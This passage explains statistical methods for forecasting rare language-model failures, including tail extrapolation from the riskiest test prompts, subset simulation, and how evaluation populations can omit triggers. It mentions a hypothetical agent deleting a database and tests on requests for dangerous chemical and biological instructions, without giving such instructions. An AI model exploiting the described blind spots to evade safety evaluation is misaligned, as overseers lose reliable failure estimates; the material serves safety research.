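They also checked the estimates against random sampling only where failures were common enough for both methods to work, and they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Subset simulation could miss a severe failure that has no milder form leading up to it. For example, an agent either deletes an important database or doesn't, whereas length rises gradually. An evaluator could score how close the agent came to deleting the database, but only by guessing which actions tend to precede the deletion.

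### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer may also want to forecast failures at a scale that it can't test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest failure chances in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p, the chance of the unwanted behaviour, for each test prompt.
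2. Convert each chance into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts, which is −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts fails 0.1% of the time, and the fitted line adds 0.5 to the top score for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast failure rate for the riskiest prompt is then about 1.5% among 10,000 prompts and 8% among 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in testing could still learn that some users would probably encounter one.

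The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the shape that produces this line. They compared their forecast with a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In the main tests, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be.

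| | Tail extrapolation | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extrapolated forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the real value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have been off by at least 3.5 on average.

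Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would give one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest chance would exceed 50%.

The forecast assumes that prompts after release will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasts for billions of prompts are untested. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

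A rare kind of prompt can make the forecast far too low even without an attacker. Suppose the model fails 90% of the time on one prompt in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 test prompts has a 98% chance of including none of these. In that case, the fitted line still predicts an 8% failure rate for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, but those 100,000 would include about two on which the model fails 90% of the time.

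*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but its test does not address this problem. The researchers randomly divided 7,725 reworded queries into a test set and a deployment set. Each query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every query in the deployment set would also have had versions in the test set.

### Inputs missing from the population

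Each method gives a probability for a different population, so their results are not interchangeable.

| Method | Population | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Cases in the sampling frame | Those much rarer than 3/n |
| Importance sampling over answers | Possible answers to one prompt | Answers that the copy seldom gives |
| Importance sampling over prompts | Prompts from a specified distribution | Triggers that the search doesn't find |
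| Subset simulation | Prompts from an artificial distribution | Those with no milder form leading to them |
| Tail extrapolation | Future prompts like those in the test | Those on rare kinds of prompt absent from the test |

None of them covers a kind of input that the population leaves out. If such inputs make up a share ε of real use, then

true rate = (1 − ε) × rate on covered inputs + ε × rate on missing inputs

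Suppose an evaluator correctly finds a failure rate of one in 10 million on the inputs the evaluation covers. If one in 10,000 real conversations is of a kind the evaluation omits, and the model fails in half of those, the true rate is about 5 per 100,000, or about 500 times higher. To claim a rate below one in a million, the evaluator would have to show that the omitted inputs are rarer than that or test them separately.

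Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. That could reveal whether a model would ever behave catastrophically, but a dangerous input might have such a tiny probability that no current method could detect its effect.

Evaluators could also take a random sample of real prompts, as in deployment simulation, and use importance sampling to estimate the chance of failure on each one. The average would estimate the failure rate in real use. How well this works depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If a model fails once in 100,000 times on every prompt, a few prompts are enough to measure the rate. If it always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss the problem 99% of the time, however precisely the evaluator estimates the chance of failure on each. In that case the 3/n bound still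 applies, with n as the number of prompts.
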